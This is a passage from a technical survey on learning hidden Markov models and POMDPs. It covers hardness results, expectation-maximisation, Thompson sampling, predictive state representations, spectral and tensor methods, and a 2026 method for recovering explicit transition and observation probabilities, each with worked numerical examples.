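A learner that can't experiment faces a harder problem. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant considered a learner that receives random input sequences with their outputs and has to predict the outputs for new ones. They connected this problem to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. A machine of polynomial size can decrypt an encrypted bit that is suitably written out. An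 attacker can produce unlimited examples of that machine's behaviour by encrypting random bits with the public key. If an efficient learner could predict the machine's output on new inputs, the attacker could use it to read other people's messages.

Gold's hardness result concerns the search for a small machine, so a learner might avoid it by representing its prediction rule some other way. Kearns and Valiant's result rules this out because it holds for every form of hypothesis. It assumes that ordinary computers cannot efficiently solve problems such as factoring, which a large quantum computer could solve, so it is evidence only about learners on ordinary computers.

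### Noisy parity inside a hidden Markov model

The evidence that hidden Markov models are hard to learn comes from a problem whose difficulty is due to noise rather than a secret key. Someone picks a secret subset of the positions 1 to n. Each example consists of n random bits and a label. The label is 1 if the bits at the secret positions contain an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, but it is flipped with some probability η. The task is to find the subset from the examples.

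Without the noise this is easy, because each example is a linear equation and slightly more than n of them usually determine the answer. With noise, solving the equations means adding them together, and the errors accumulate. If each label is wrong 10 percent of the time, the sum of 20 labels is right only 50.6 percent of the time. The obstacle is computation, since a learner with unlimited time could find the answer by testing all 2ⁿ subsets against a modest number of examples.

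Mossel and Roch used this problem in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* (2005). In one version of the construction, each hidden state consists of the position i, the bit x at that position, and the parity c of the bits seen so far at secret positions.

1. The state (i, x, c) emits the bit x.
2. The chain draws the next bit with a fair coin and moves to position i + 1. If that position is secret and the new bit is 1, c changes; otherwise it stays the same.
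3. After position n, the chain moves to one of two label states, according to c. The label state emits c with probability 1 − η and the opposite bit with probability η. The chain then starts again.

The model has at most 4n + 2 states, and every n + 1 observations form one example of the parity problem. Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn such a model well enough to predict its observations accurately. For most choices of the n bits, the learned model would then give the correct label a probability above one half, so the more probable label would be the true parity. To test whether position i is in the secret subset, the learner draws random bits, flips bit i, checks whether the predicted parity changes, and takes a majority vote over many trials. Repeating this for all n positions recovers the subset, so an efficient algorithm for learning all hidden Markov models would solve parity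 with noise.

An agent that could choose the bits would not need the algorithm, because it could flip one bit at a time in the environment itself and repeat each trial until the noise averaged out. The hidden Markov model is hard to learn because the learner can only observe its output.

The construction also depends on transition and observation matrices that lack full rank. The states (i, 0, c) and (i, 1, c) have equal rows in the transition matrix, because the bit already emitted affects the future only through c. The states (i, x, 0) and (i, x, 1) emit the same bit, so their rows in the observation matrix are equal too. The reduction therefore doesn't apply to models in which both matrices have full rank. Mossel and Roch found an efficient algorithm for those models, and the work in the next section grew out of it.

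### Expectation-maximisation

Practitioners mostly fit hidden Markov models with expectation-maximisation, a method that Leonard Baum and Lloyd Welch developed for these models in the 1960s, also called Baum–Welch. It starts from a guess at the transition and observation probabilities and repeats two steps. The first step uses the current guess to compute how probable each hidden state and each transition is at every moment, given the whole record. The second treats these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the model from them. For example, the new probability of moving from s to s′ is the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of departures from s. No round makes the recorded data less probable under the model.

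The Tiger problem gives a case small enough to follow by hand. An onlooker has many pairs of sounds, 74.5 percent of which agree, and assumes that listening is equally reliable on both sides. If the current guess at the reliability is p, a round of the method gives

p_new = 0.745 · p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) + 0.1275

From a first guess of 0.6, the estimates rise through 0.643, 0.697, 0.754 and 0.801 and on to the true 0.85. From 0.4 they fall to 0.15, which is the same model with the two sides relabelled. From 0.5 they do not move, because a model in which listening gives no information assigns both sides equal probability after any sounds. The fractional counts are then equal too, so the next estimate is 0.5 again.

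Here a slightly different first guess is enough to escape. Larger models can have wrong solutions that every small change makes worse, and the method stops at those too. For example, two guessed states may split one true state between them while a third covers two true states. The usual remedy is to restart from many random guesses and keep the model that makes the data most probable. This often helps but is not guaranteed to find the right model.

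### Agents that assume no bound on the number of states

L* and Baum–Welch both look for a model with finitely many states. A Bayesian agent can instead start with a prior over an infinite list of possible environments, such as all those a computer program could simulate, and adjust the weights as observations arrive. It predicts by taking the weighted average of the predictions of all the environments on the list. If the true environment has prior weight w, this average gives any sequence of observations at least w times its true probability. The agent's expected total prediction error, measured as the gap between the logarithms of the true and predicted probabilities, is therefore at most ln(1/w). For a prior weight of one in a million, this bound is 13.8, however long the agent runs.

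David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a stronger form of convergence in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). If a Bayesian gives positive probability to every event that truly has positive probability, then with probability one its forecast of the whole future approaches the forecast made from the true probabilities. Any prior that puts positive weight on the true environment meets this condition.

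This theorem covers only the future that the agent's own behaviour brings about. Suppose an agent can leave a room by two doors and always takes the left one. Its prior says that the right-hand door is equally likely to lead to a garden or a pit. After ten thousand trips, it predicts its own path almost perfectly, but it still gives the garden probability one half. Acting optimally under the prior does not force the agent to try the other door either. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a Bayes-optimal agent can stay on a fixed policy indefinitely if its prior is pessimistic enough, meaning that any departure from that policy probably leads to permanent disaster.

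Thompson sampling makes the agent explore. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then draws again. Eventually it draws the environment with the garden and opens the right-hand door. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) that, for any countable list of environments that contains the true one, the expected gap between the value of the agent's behaviour and the best value attainable from its current situation tends to zero. The theorem doesn't limit the number of states or assume that the environment is Markov. It also doesn't bound how long convergence takes, which can be exponential in the length of a combination lock on the list.

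If there is a pit behind the right-hand door, the same draw sends the agent into it. The gap still closes, because the agent can do nothing better once it is in the pit. Regret keeps growing, because it compares the agent with one that never fell in.

No learning algorithm can avoid this in general. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and its first press fixes its reward forever, at 1 per step for one button and 0 for the other. The agent has no way to tell beforehand which button is which. If it presses left first with probability q, its expected regret after K steps is (1 − q)K if left is the good button and qK if right is. The larger of these is at least K/2.

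Leike and colleagues therefore assume *recoverability* for their regret result. Whatever the agent has done, the best value it can still attain must approach, over time, the value that an agent acting optimally throughout could expect. Under this assumption and mild conditions on how the agent discounts later rewards, the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than the number of steps. Rivest and Schapire excluded traps more strictly by requiring a path from every state to every other.

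## Predictive states and the spectral algorithm (2000 to 2015)

Expectation-maximisation can converge to a wrong model because it relies on guesses about which hidden states produced the data. Around 2000, researchers began to avoid this guessing by building models only from probabilities that a learner can estimate by counting.

Jaeger's *Observable operator models for discrete stochastic time series* (2000) used a kind of weighted automaton with one matrix per observation, whose entries may be negative. These *observable operator models* must still give every sequence a nonnegative probability, and the probabilities of all sequences of a given length must add up to one.

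Jaeger also gave a way to learn such a model by counting. The learner picks m groups of pasts and m groups of futures, where m is the dimension of the model. It counts how often each group of futures follows each group of pasts, giving a table V, and how often it does so with the observation x in between, giving a table W_x. The matrix for x is W_x times the inverse of V. Jaeger tested the method on a "probability clock", a process much like the ticking device that no finite HMM can produce. From 30,000 observations, the learner built a three-dimensional model whose matrix entries were off by 0.0038 on average. An HMM would need at least six states to approximate the process reasonably well.

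The quality of the result depends on how the groups are chosen, and Jaeger had only rules of thumb for choosing them. The process also includes no actions.

### Predictions as the state

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) extended the idea to agents that act, using *tests*. A test is a sequence of future actions and the observations that might follow, and its probability is the chance of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A *predictive state representation* (PSR) is a list of test probabilities from which the agent can work out the probability of every other test.

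Their example has five states in a row. "Float" moves the agent one state left or right at random, and "reset" moves it to the right-hand end. The agent observes 1 if it resets when already at the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise. The chance that a reset gives 1 is 1 straight after another reset, 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, and it then falls towards 0.2. A record of the last k steps can't predict this for any fixed k, because the agent may have floated more than k times. A PSR can, with as few as two tests if the update may be nonlinear. The first test is to reset and see 1, and the second is to float once, then reset and see 1.

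Littman and colleagues focused on *linear* PSRs, in which every test probability is a fixed weighted sum of the probabilities on the list. They proved that a linear PSR never needs more tests than the smallest equivalent POMDP has states. The float example needs five tests.

*Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012; first presented in 2004) derived linear PSRs from a table with a row for every history and a column for every test. Each entry is the probability of the test given the history. The table is the Hankel matrix with each row divided by the probability of its history, so it has the same rank. If the rank is k, then k of its columns can be chosen so that every other column is a weighted sum of them. The tests for those k columns are the *core tests*, and their probabilities given the history so far are the state.

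After the agent takes action a and observes o, the new probability of a core test q is

p(q | h, a, o) = p(a, o, then q | h) / p(a, o | h)

where h is the old history. Both the numerator and the denominator are probabilities of tests that start from h, so both are weighted sums of the old core-test probabilities. The weights for all the numerators form an *update matrix* M_ao, with one column for each core test. The weights for the denominator form a vector m_ao. If p(Q | h) is the row of core-test probabilities, then

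p(Q | h, a, o) = p(Q | h)·M_ao / (p(Q | h)·m_ao)

In the Tiger problem, the two core tests can be "listen and hear left" and "listen and hear right". Their probabilities sum to one, so the agent only has to store the first. This is the number q = 0.15 + 0.7b from the first section, where b is the belief that the tiger is on the left. The probability of hearing "left" twice in a row is

0.7225b + 0.0225(1 − b) = q − 0.1275

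Here q is the probability that the agent hears "left" next. The probability of hearing "left" twice is q − 0.1275, so after hearing "left" the agent divides this by q to get the new value, (q − 0.1275)/q. The probability of hearing "right" and then "left" is 0.1275 wherever the tiger is, so after "right" the new value is 0.1275/(1 − q). These rules use only q, and they give the same values as updating the belief and converting it to q.

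The agent can also use q to decide when to act, since opening the right-hand door gives a positive reward on average when q is above 0.786.

### The spectral algorithm

Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, gave an algorithm that chooses the useful combinations of futures itself, and proved how much data it needs. It applies to HMMs, which have no actions. Its inputs are the number of hidden states, m, and N triples of consecutive observations, each from a separate run with the same starting distribution.

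1. Count how often each single observation, pair and triple occurs. The vector p holds the probability p(i) that the first observation is i. The table P holds the probability P(i, j) that the first is j and the second is i. For each possible observation x, the table P_x holds the probability P_x(i, j) that the first is j, the second is x and the third is i.
2. Compute the *singular value decomposition* of P. This writes the table as a sum of simple tables, each the product of one column and one row, with a weight called a singular value. Keep the columns with the m largest singular values, and put them side by side in a matrix U.
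3. Form a start vector b = Uᵀp, an end vector e = (PᵀU)⁺p, and for each observation x an operator B_x = (UᵀP_x)(UᵀP)⁺. The raised T swaps rows and columns, and the raised plus is the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that are not square.
4. Predict the probability of a sequence x₁, …, x_t by multiplying: eᵀ·B_{x_t}⋯B_{x₁}·b.

Under the conditions below, the true table P has exactly m nonzero singular values. Errors in the counts make the other singular values of the estimated table slightly positive, and the second step discards them. With 10,000 possible words and 10 hidden states, this replaces a table of 100 million entries with operators of 100 entries each.

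When the counts are exact, a short proof shows that the prediction is right. Let π be the starting distribution, T(i, j) the probability of moving from state j to state i, and O(i, s) the probability that state s produces observation i. Let A_x be the matrix whose (i, j) entry, T(i, j)·O(x, j), is the probability of producing x in state j and then moving to state i. The true probability of a sequence x₁, …, x_t is 1ᵀ·A_{x_t}⋯A_{x₁}·π, where 1 is a vector of ones.

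Let R = T·diag(π)·Oᵀ, whose entries are the joint probabilities of the first observation and the second hidden state. A pair consists of these and the observation made in the second state, so P = O·R. A triple has one more observation and one more move, so P_x = O·A_x·R. Now write S = UᵀO, which is an m × m matrix, and suppose that it has an inverse. Then

UᵀP = S·R, and so R = S⁻¹·(UᵀP)

UᵀP_x = S·A_x·R = S·A_x·S⁻¹·(UᵀP)

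Multiplying the second line by the pseudo-inverse of UᵀP gives B_x = S·A_x·S⁻¹. The same steps give b = S·π and eᵀ = 1ᵀ·S⁻¹. In the product for a sequence, every S⁻¹ meets an S and cancels:

1ᵀS⁻¹·(S·A_{x_t}·S⁻¹)⋯(S·A_{x₁}·S⁻¹)·Sπ = 1ᵀ·A_{x_t}⋯A_{x₁}·π

S is a similarity transform that the learner does not know, and the predictions do not depend on it.

### A case by hand

Suppose a machine with two hidden states shows a green or a red light at every step. It stays in state 1 with probability 0.9 and in state 2 with probability 0.8, so in the long run it spends two thirds of its time in state 1. The light is green with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2.

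The probability of green is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 19/30. With green listed first, exact counts would give

p = (19, 11)/30

P = [13.2, 5.8; 5.8, 5.2]/30

P_green = [9.48, 3.72; 3.72, 2.08]/30

With two states and two colours, the second step has nothing to discard. Any invertible U then gives the same predictions, so U can be the identity matrix, and the operator for green is P_green times the inverse of P:

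B_green = [0.792, −0.168; 0.208, 0.168]

The same calculation for red gives B_red = [0.098, 0.358; −0.098, 0.642]. The start vector is p and the end vector is (1, 1).

Multiplying p by B_green gives (0.440, 0.193), the probabilities of green then green and of green then red. A second multiplication gives (0.316, 0.124), and a third gives (0.229, 0.087). The probability of four greens in a row is therefore 0.229, which matches the true model even though the learner counted no sequence longer than three observations.

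### Conditions and sample size

The proof requires S to be invertible. Hsu and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that every hidden state has positive probability at the start and that both O and T have rank m. The condition on O means that no state's distribution of observations is a weighted sum of the other states' distributions. The noisy-parity model of the previous section violates both rank conditions. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model with more hidden states than possible observations always violates the condition on O. When two states produce the same observations but lead to different states, Hsu and colleagues suggest counting blocks of consecutive observations instead of single ones. Siddiqi, Boots and Gordon later showed that the algorithm still works when the rank of T is lower than the number of states, and that the operators then need only as many dimensions as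 that rank.

With finite data the counts are slightly wrong, and the third step can magnify the errors because it divides by the singular values of P. Let σ_P be the mth largest singular value of P and σ_O that of O. Hsu and colleagues prove that the predicted probabilities of all sequences of length t differ from the true ones by at most ε in total, with probability at least 1 − η, if

N ≥ C·(t²/ε²)·[m/(σ_O²·σ_P⁴) + m·n₀/(σ_O²·σ_P²)]·log(1/η)

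where C is a constant and n₀ is the number of common observations that together account for nearly all the probability. The total number of possible observations does not appear, which helps with language, where a small share of the words makes up most of a text. Errors in the operators add up over a sequence instead of multiplying, so the requirement grows only with the square of its length.

The bound depends much more steeply on the singular values. In the machine with the light, σ_P is 0.072 and σ_O is 0.50. If state 2 showed green with probability 0.7 instead of 0.3, the two states would be harder to tell apart, and σ_P would fall to 0.0024 and σ_O to 0.089. The first term of the bound would grow by a factor of about 24 million. The bound is an upper limit on the data the algorithm needs, and it may need far less. But the proof only applies once the error in P is below a third of σ_P.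 At 95 percent confidence, Hsu and colleagues' bound on the counting error guarantees this once there are about 16,000 triples for the original machine, or 14 million for the altered one.

A second theorem bounds the error in predicting the next observation from all the earlier ones. The bound does not grow with the length of the history, because each new observation corrects the internal state. The theorem needs more data than the first, and it assumes that every A_x has only positive entries, so that any state can produce any observation and then move to any state.

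Control engineers had long used singular value decompositions to find hidden states by comparing past and future measurements, an approach called *subspace identification*. Hsu and colleagues adapted it to hidden Markov models (HMMs). Most of the engineers' algorithms can't learn an HMM directly because they assume that the noise does not depend on the hidden state.

The leaking tanks from the section on identifiability show why some systems need many more measurements than others. Suppose the gauge has a random error of about 0.1 litres, and the experimenter varies the inflow at random by about one litre a minute. Fitting each reading as a weighted sum of the previous hundred inputs gives estimates of the responses h₁, h₂, h₃, …, without bringing the system to rest. After N readings, each estimate is off by about 0.1/√N, which is 0.001 for 10,000 readings. Ho and Kalman's method then inverts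 the table [2, 1.3; 1.3, 0.97], whose smaller singular value is 0.087, so an error of 0.001 has little effect. If the tanks kept 90 and 80 percent of their water instead of 90 and 40, the table would be [2, 1.7; 1.7, 1.45]. Its smaller singular value is 0.0029, and the same error would be about a third of that. Reducing the error to the same fraction of the singular value as before would take about 900 times as many readings.

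### Adding actions

Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009), in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, extended the spectral algorithm to agents that act. Their version counts how often each test succeeds after each group of histories, and how often it does so with a particular action and observation between the history and the test. The formulas for U and the operators stay the same, and each pair of action and observation has its own operator B_ao. The estimates converge to the true PSR, up to a similarity transform, as the amount of data grows.

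Boots and colleagues tried the algorithm on a simulated robot in a square arena with coloured walls and an obstacle in the middle. The robot's only input was a 16 × 16 pixel camera image. It could step forward or stay put while turning 15 degrees left, 15 degrees right or not at all, and each movement included some random error. The training data were 10,000 runs of seven random actions, each from a random position. There were too many possible images to count how often each occurred, so they replaced the counts with averages of similarity scores, which measured how closely each image sequence resembled a set of recorded ones. The learned state had only five dimensions, and its layout when plotted matched the main features of the arena.

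Boots and colleagues then gave the robot a goal, to face the blue wall from close up, and computed a policy in the learned model. From 100 random starts, the robot reached the goal 78 times and got stuck the other 22 times alternating between actions that cancelled out, such as left and right turns. Its successful paths were nearly as short as the shortest possible ones, which a search program found using the robot's true position. The researchers had chosen five dimensions because that was the smallest model that gave good policies, so the experiment doesn't show that a learner could have picked the size from the data alone. They believed this was the first time anyone had learned a model for a simulated robot under partial observability with an algorithm proved to converge, and then planned successfully in it.

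The robot's actions during training were random, which avoids the bias that arises in the counts when actions depend on earlier observations. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem listens once, then listens again with probability 0.9 if it heard "left" and 0.1 if it heard "right". In 1,000 trials, it hears "left" first about 500 times, listens again in about 450 of these, and hears "left" again in about 335. It also listens again in about 50 of the trials that began with "right". Dividing 335 by the 500 trials with two listens gives an estimate of 0.67 for the probability of hearing "left" twice when listening twice. The true value is 0.3725. The estimate is too high because trials that began with "left" are over-represented among those with two listens.

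If the learner knows the agent's policy, it can correct this by dividing each trial's count by the probability that the agent chose those actions, given what the agent had observed. The 335 trials then count as 335/0.9, or about 372, out of 1,000, which is correct. The correction works only if the agent sometimes takes every action the learner wants to know about. If the agent never listened again after hearing "right", there would be no such trials to reweight.

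Boots and colleagues also assume that the agent can return to a fixed distribution of histories, for example by a reset. Without a reset, they cut a single long record into pieces and treat each piece as a fresh start. The resulting tables are only approximately right, because earlier actions affect which histories come later, but Boots and colleagues report that the approximation is often good in practice.

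### Negative probabilities and missing states

A learned operator model can predict negative probabilities. Jaeger's smallest example, a record of 20 symbols, gives a two-dimensional model that assigns the sequence b, a, b, a, b a probability of −0.00029. The exact model would never do this, but estimation errors can push the matrices slightly outside the set of valid models. Jaeger knew of no procedure for deciding whether given matrices will ever produce a negative probability, or for finding the nearest valid ones.

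In practice, users adjust predictions that fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Hsu and colleagues note that cutting joint probabilities off at these limits can only reduce the total error, and Boots and colleagues replace negative values with a small positive number. The report *Norm observable operator models* treats negative probabilities as an unsolved problem and a serious obstacle to using these models in place of HMMs. It proposes computing probabilities with a nonlinear function of the state, which avoids negative values.

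The method also doesn't produce explicit hidden states. A PSR doesn't have to be relearned for a new goal if the observations reveal whether the agent has reached it, although Shaw and colleagues write that it must be relearned whenever the goal changes. Boots and colleagues set their robot's goal after learning the model, by assigning rewards to the recorded images and fitting those rewards as a linear function of the learned state. A different target image would only have required fitting the rewards again.

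A goal that refers to a hidden state is harder to set. In the machine with the light, suppose a user wants to reward state 2. The probability of state 2 is −0.4 times the first entry of the learned state plus 1.6 times the second. At the start this gives −0.4 × 0.633 + 1.6 × 0.367 = 0.333, the correct value. But the weights come from the inverse of O, which the algorithm never estimates. Hsu and colleagues describe how to recover O and T with a step from Mossel and Roch's algorithm, but they consider it generally unstable and leave it out of their method.

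## Recovering explicit transition and observation probabilities (2012 to 2026)

The first section worked out the reliability of listening in the Tiger problem from pairs of sounds by assuming that the tiger is equally likely to be on either side and that listening is equally reliable on both. Pairs are not enough without those assumptions. Suppose the tiger were on the left 60 percent of the time, and the agent heard "left" with probability 0.786 when it was there and 0.071 when it was on the right. Two sounds would then both be "left" with probability 0.3725, as in the real problem, and the other pairs would match too. Triples distinguish the two models, because three sounds in a row are all "left" with probability 0.309 in the real problem and 0.291 in the other.

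### Three views of one hidden state

*Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) presents a general method that uses tables of observation pairs and triples. A *tensor* is a table with any number of dimensions, and the method decomposes a three-dimensional one. It needs three *views* of a hidden state, which are observations that are independent of one another given the state. In the tiger problem, three listens behind the same closed doors are such views, because the tiger doesn't move between them. In a hidden Markov model, the observations before, at and after a given moment are three views of the state at that moment.

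Let wᵢ be the probability of hidden state i, and μᵢ the list of its observation probabilities. When all three views have the same probabilities given the state, the tables of pairs and triples are

M₂ = Σᵢ wᵢ · μᵢ ⊗ μᵢ

M₃ = Σᵢ wᵢ · μᵢ ⊗ μᵢ ⊗ μᵢ

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next. The learner first *whitens* the data: it finds a matrix W for which WᵀM₂W is the identity matrix. In the new coordinates, the vectors vᵢ = √wᵢ · Wᵀμᵢ have length one and are at right angles to each other. The pair table is now Σᵢ vᵢ ⊗ vᵢ, which is the identity for any set of perpendicular unit vectors, so it gives no information about which set is the right one. The triple table becomes Σᵢ (1/√wᵢ) · vᵢ ⊗ vᵢ ⊗ vᵢ, and only one set of perpendicular vectors produces it.

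To find that set, the learner starts with an arbitrary vector u, multiplies the triple table by u along two of its three dimensions, rescales the result to length one, replaces u with the result and repeats. The process converges to one of the vᵢ. The learner then subtracts the corresponding term from the table and starts again to find the next vector.

In the Tiger problem, the whitened coordinates of a pair of probabilities (a, b) for "left" and "right" are u₁ = a + b and u₂ = (a − b)/0.7. Multiplying by the triple table takes (u₁, u₂) to (u₁² + u₂², 2u₁u₂). If u₂/u₁ starts at 0.2, repeated multiplication takes it to 0.385, 0.670, 0.925 and 0.997, converging to 1. If it starts negative, it converges to −1. The two hidden states therefore have whitened coordinates (1, 1) and (1, −1). Solving for a and b gives (0.85, 0.15) for the first state and (0.15, 0.85) for the second. At either fixed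 point, multiplication stretches a unit vector by √2, which equals 1/√w, so each state has probability w = 1/2. The learner did not assume that observations are equally reliable in both states or that the states are equally frequent.

In most hidden Markov models the state changes between observations, so the three views have different probabilities given the state in the middle. The learner then uses the pair tables to compute matrices, and multiplies two of the views by them so that their averages in each hidden state match those of the third. Decomposing tables with this structure is computationally tractable, although decomposing an arbitrary three-way table is not. Anandkumar and colleagues also proved that small errors in the tables cause only small errors in the recovered vectors.

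### One action at a time

Actions complicate this, because an agent that looks at its observation before acting makes the next observation depend on the present one by a route other than the hidden state. Azizzadenesheli, Lazaric and Anandkumar (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning of POMDPs using Spectral Methods*, restricted the agent to rules that choose each action from the latest observation alone, with some randomness. Among the steps at which such an agent took one particular action, the views are again independent given the hidden state. The method has five steps:

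1. For each action a, collect every step at which the agent took it.
2. Take the previous action, observation and reward as the past view, the current observation and reward as the present view, and the next observation as the future view.
3. Decompose the triple table. This gives, for each hidden state, the probabilities of the next observation after a. The pair tables then give the probabilities of the present view.
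4. Correct the present view for the agent's choices, which yields the observation probabilities O. Multiply the future view by the pseudo-inverse of O, which yields the transitions under a.
5. Match the hidden states across actions. Each decomposition numbers them in its own order, but O is the same for all actions, so the learner pairs up the states whose observation probabilities are closest.

The correction in the fourth step works like the one in the previous section. The learner divides each observation's share of the steps by the probability that the agent takes action a after that observation, and then rescales.

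The errors in the estimated observation, reward and transition probabilities shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent took the action. The transition error also has an extra factor for the number of states. The agent must also visit every state often. The decomposition reconstructs the estimates for all states together, so a rarely visited state can make all of them inaccurate, whereas in an ordinary MDP it affects only its own estimates.

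Guo, Doroudi and Brunskill used a similar decomposition in *A PAC RL Algorithm for Episodic POMDPs* (2016). Their agent acts at random until it has enough data to estimate the model, then computes a policy. They proved that it needs a polynomial number of samples.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues assume that O has full column rank, which requires at least as many observations as states, and that every action's transition matrix is invertible. Tiger violates the second assumption because opening a door resets the tiger, which makes the future view the same in both hidden states. The ranks of the three views then add up to five, but Kruskal's condition, from the section on identifiability, requires at least six for two states. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues show how to relax the condition on O by adding the next action and reward to the future view, but this does not help with Tiger because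 nothing after the reset depends on where the tiger was.

### One change of basis for every action

In January 2026, Shaw and colleagues removed the requirement that every action be invertible. The spectral algorithm from the previous section produces an update matrix for each pair of action and observation, and all of these matrices are transformed by the same unknown similarity transform P. An informative action can therefore be used to recover P for the other actions.

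The agent acts uniformly at random and keeps one long record. Shaw and colleagues assume that it keeps returning to every state and doesn't get caught in a fixed cycle. They also assume that the two factors of the Hankel matrix, which link pasts to hidden states and hidden states to futures, both have rank equal to the number of states. If every action has invertible transitions and full-rank observations, this holds automatically, but it also holds in many problems where some actions have neither. In their notation the observation depends on the state in which the agent acts, not the one it lands in. O_ao is a diagonal matrix with the probability of observing o in each state under action a, and T_a is the transition matrix of a. The method runs as follows:

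1. Estimate each Hankel entry by counting how often its sequence of actions and observations occurs in the record, and dividing by how often its actions occur.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition and drop the small singular values. The number that remain is the estimated number of hidden states.
3. Compute the update matrices as in the spectral algorithm. Each equals M_ao = P·O_ao·T_a·P⁻¹, with the same P throughout. (The section on identifiability wrote this relation with P and P⁻¹ exchanged.)
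4. Add up M_ao over all observations. The matrices O_ao add up to the identity, which leaves M_a = P·T_a·P⁻¹.
5. For each action whose M_a is safely invertible, multiply M_ao by the inverse of M_a. The transitions cancel, and P·O_ao·P⁻¹ remains.
6. Add up all the matrices from the fifth step with random weights, and compute the eigenvectors of the sum.
7. Rescale the eigenvectors so that they add up to the end vector of the spectral model.

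The eigenvectors in the sixth step are the columns of P, up to their length. All the matrices P·O_ao·P⁻¹ share them, and the eigenvalues are the probabilities of observing o in the different states. Any one of these matrices may have repeated eigenvalues, which leave its eigenvectors ambiguous. One of the test problems, a hallway with three positions, shows how this happens. The agent observes "end-left" or "end-right", and the probability of "end-left" depends on the position and on the direction in which the agent tries to move:

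| Position | Trying to move left | Trying to move right |
|---|---|---|
| Left end | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Right end | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Neither action alone separates all three positions, but the two together do. In a randomly weighted sum, each position's eigenvalue is a random mixture of all its observation probabilities. If two positions differ in any of these probabilities, their eigenvalues differ with probability one. The method can therefore recover a hallway with three states and only two observations.

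The seventh step is needed because an eigenvector can have any length. The end vector equals P times a vector of ones, which is the sum of P's columns, so it determines how long each column must be. Once P is known, P⁻¹·M_ao·P equals O_ao·T_a for every action, invertible or not. Each row of T_a sums to one, so the row sums of this product are the observation probabilities, and dividing each row by its sum gives the transition probabilities.

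### The method on Tiger

The Hankel table in the section on identifiability gave the matrix [0, −0.1275; 1, 1] for hearing "left", and the same calculation gives [1, 0.1275; −1, 0] for hearing "right". They add up to the identity, since listening does not move the tiger. If the agent treats payoffs as observations, the matrix for opening the left door and losing 100 is

[−0.214, −0.107; 1.429, 0.714]

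and the one for opening it and winning 10 is [1.214, 0.607; −1.429, −0.714]. These add up to [1, 0.5; 0, 0], which has no inverse, so the fifth step uses only listening.

Suppose the random weights are 0.6 for "left" and −0.8 for "right". The weighted sum is [−0.8, −0.1785; 1.4, 0.6], with eigenvalues 0.39 and −0.59 and eigenvectors (−0.15, 1) and (−0.85, 1). The end vector is (1, 0). To add up to it, the eigenvectors must be multiplied by 1/0.7 and −1/0.7, which gives

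P = [−0.214, 1.214; 1.429, −1.429]

Transforming the matrix for "left" gives [0.85, 0; 0, 0.15], the true reliabilities. Transforming the matrix for losing 100 gives [0.5, 0.5; 0, 0]. Its row sums are 1 and 0, so opening the left door always loses 100 in one state and never in the other. The first row also shows that the tiger is then equally likely to be behind either door. The learner has thus recovered the transitions of an action whose transition matrix has no inverse. In Shaw and colleagues' own run, the model learned from 100,000 steps closely matched the true one.

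### States that look alike

The random weights cannot separate two states that give the same observations under every invertible action. Shaw and colleagues group such states and call the grouping a *full-rank observability partition*, where "full-rank" means that only invertible actions count. If every group contains one state, the method recovers the whole POMDP. If not, it recovers the probability of being in each group, the observation probabilities of each group, and the transitions between groups. The entries for individual states within a group are meaningful only when summed to give these probabilities.

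Their running example, Sense-Float-Reset, adapts the float example from the section on predictive states, with the reset state now at the left-hand end. It adds an action, "sense", that gives the same observation as "reset" but doesn't move the agent. The agent receives a reward of 1 for acting in the state next to the left-hand end, and the learner counts rewards as observations. The two leftmost states are therefore distinct, and all the others form a single group. With three states, that group contains only one state, but with four, it merges the last two.

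How much this matters depends on how many actions are invertible. A deterministic action is not invertible if it sends two states to the same place. But Shaw and colleagues prove that such an action becomes invertible if it sometimes fails and leaves the state unchanged, as long as its success probability is not one half or one. For example, pulling a drawer always leaves it open, whether it started closed or open, so the two rows of the transition matrix are equal. If the gripper slips one time in ten, the rows for a closed and an open drawer become (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 1), where the first entry is the probability that the drawer ends up closed. The rows now differ, so the pull is invertible.

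### What the experiments found

Shaw and colleagues tested the method on Tiger, on Sense-Float-Reset with three and four states, and on a small T-Maze, in which a signal at the start indicates which way to turn at the end of a corridor. They ran each experiment with 100 random seeds and compared the method with a linear PSR and with expectation-maximisation, which they gave the number of states the PSR had found. The method's estimates of the observation probabilities and of the transitions between groups approached the true values, while expectation-maximisation settled on wrong matrices. A planner earned roughly the same reward whether it used the learned POMDP, the PSR or the true model.

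The argument for explicit models comes from the hallway tests described in the first section, since a PSR was enough for the planner in the result above. In the hallway tests, the researchers chose the goal, staying in the middle, only after learning. They found the middle by reading the learned observation matrices. In the hallway shown above, the middle is the state where "end-left" is likely when the agent tries to move left and "end-right" is likely when it tries to move right. In a noisier version, where the middle gives either observation with probability one half, it is the state with the most random observations. The researchers then gave that state a reward of 1 per step.

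Rewards defined on observations failed in the noisier hallway because an agent that considers all three positions equally likely expects "end-left" with probability (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3 = 0.5, the same as when it knows it is in the middle.

The method needs large amounts of data even for small problems. In T-Mazes with 10 million steps of data, the total error in the observation probabilities was about 0.03 for four states under good settings, and 0.3 or more for eight. For 14 states, no setting the researchers tried gave the right number of states in any of 20 runs. The Hankel matrix must contain pasts and futures long enough to separate all the states, and its size grows exponentially with their length. The user must also choose the cut-off for small singular values by hand, and a poor choice gives the wrong number of states. Zhang and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only in the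 limit of infinite data.

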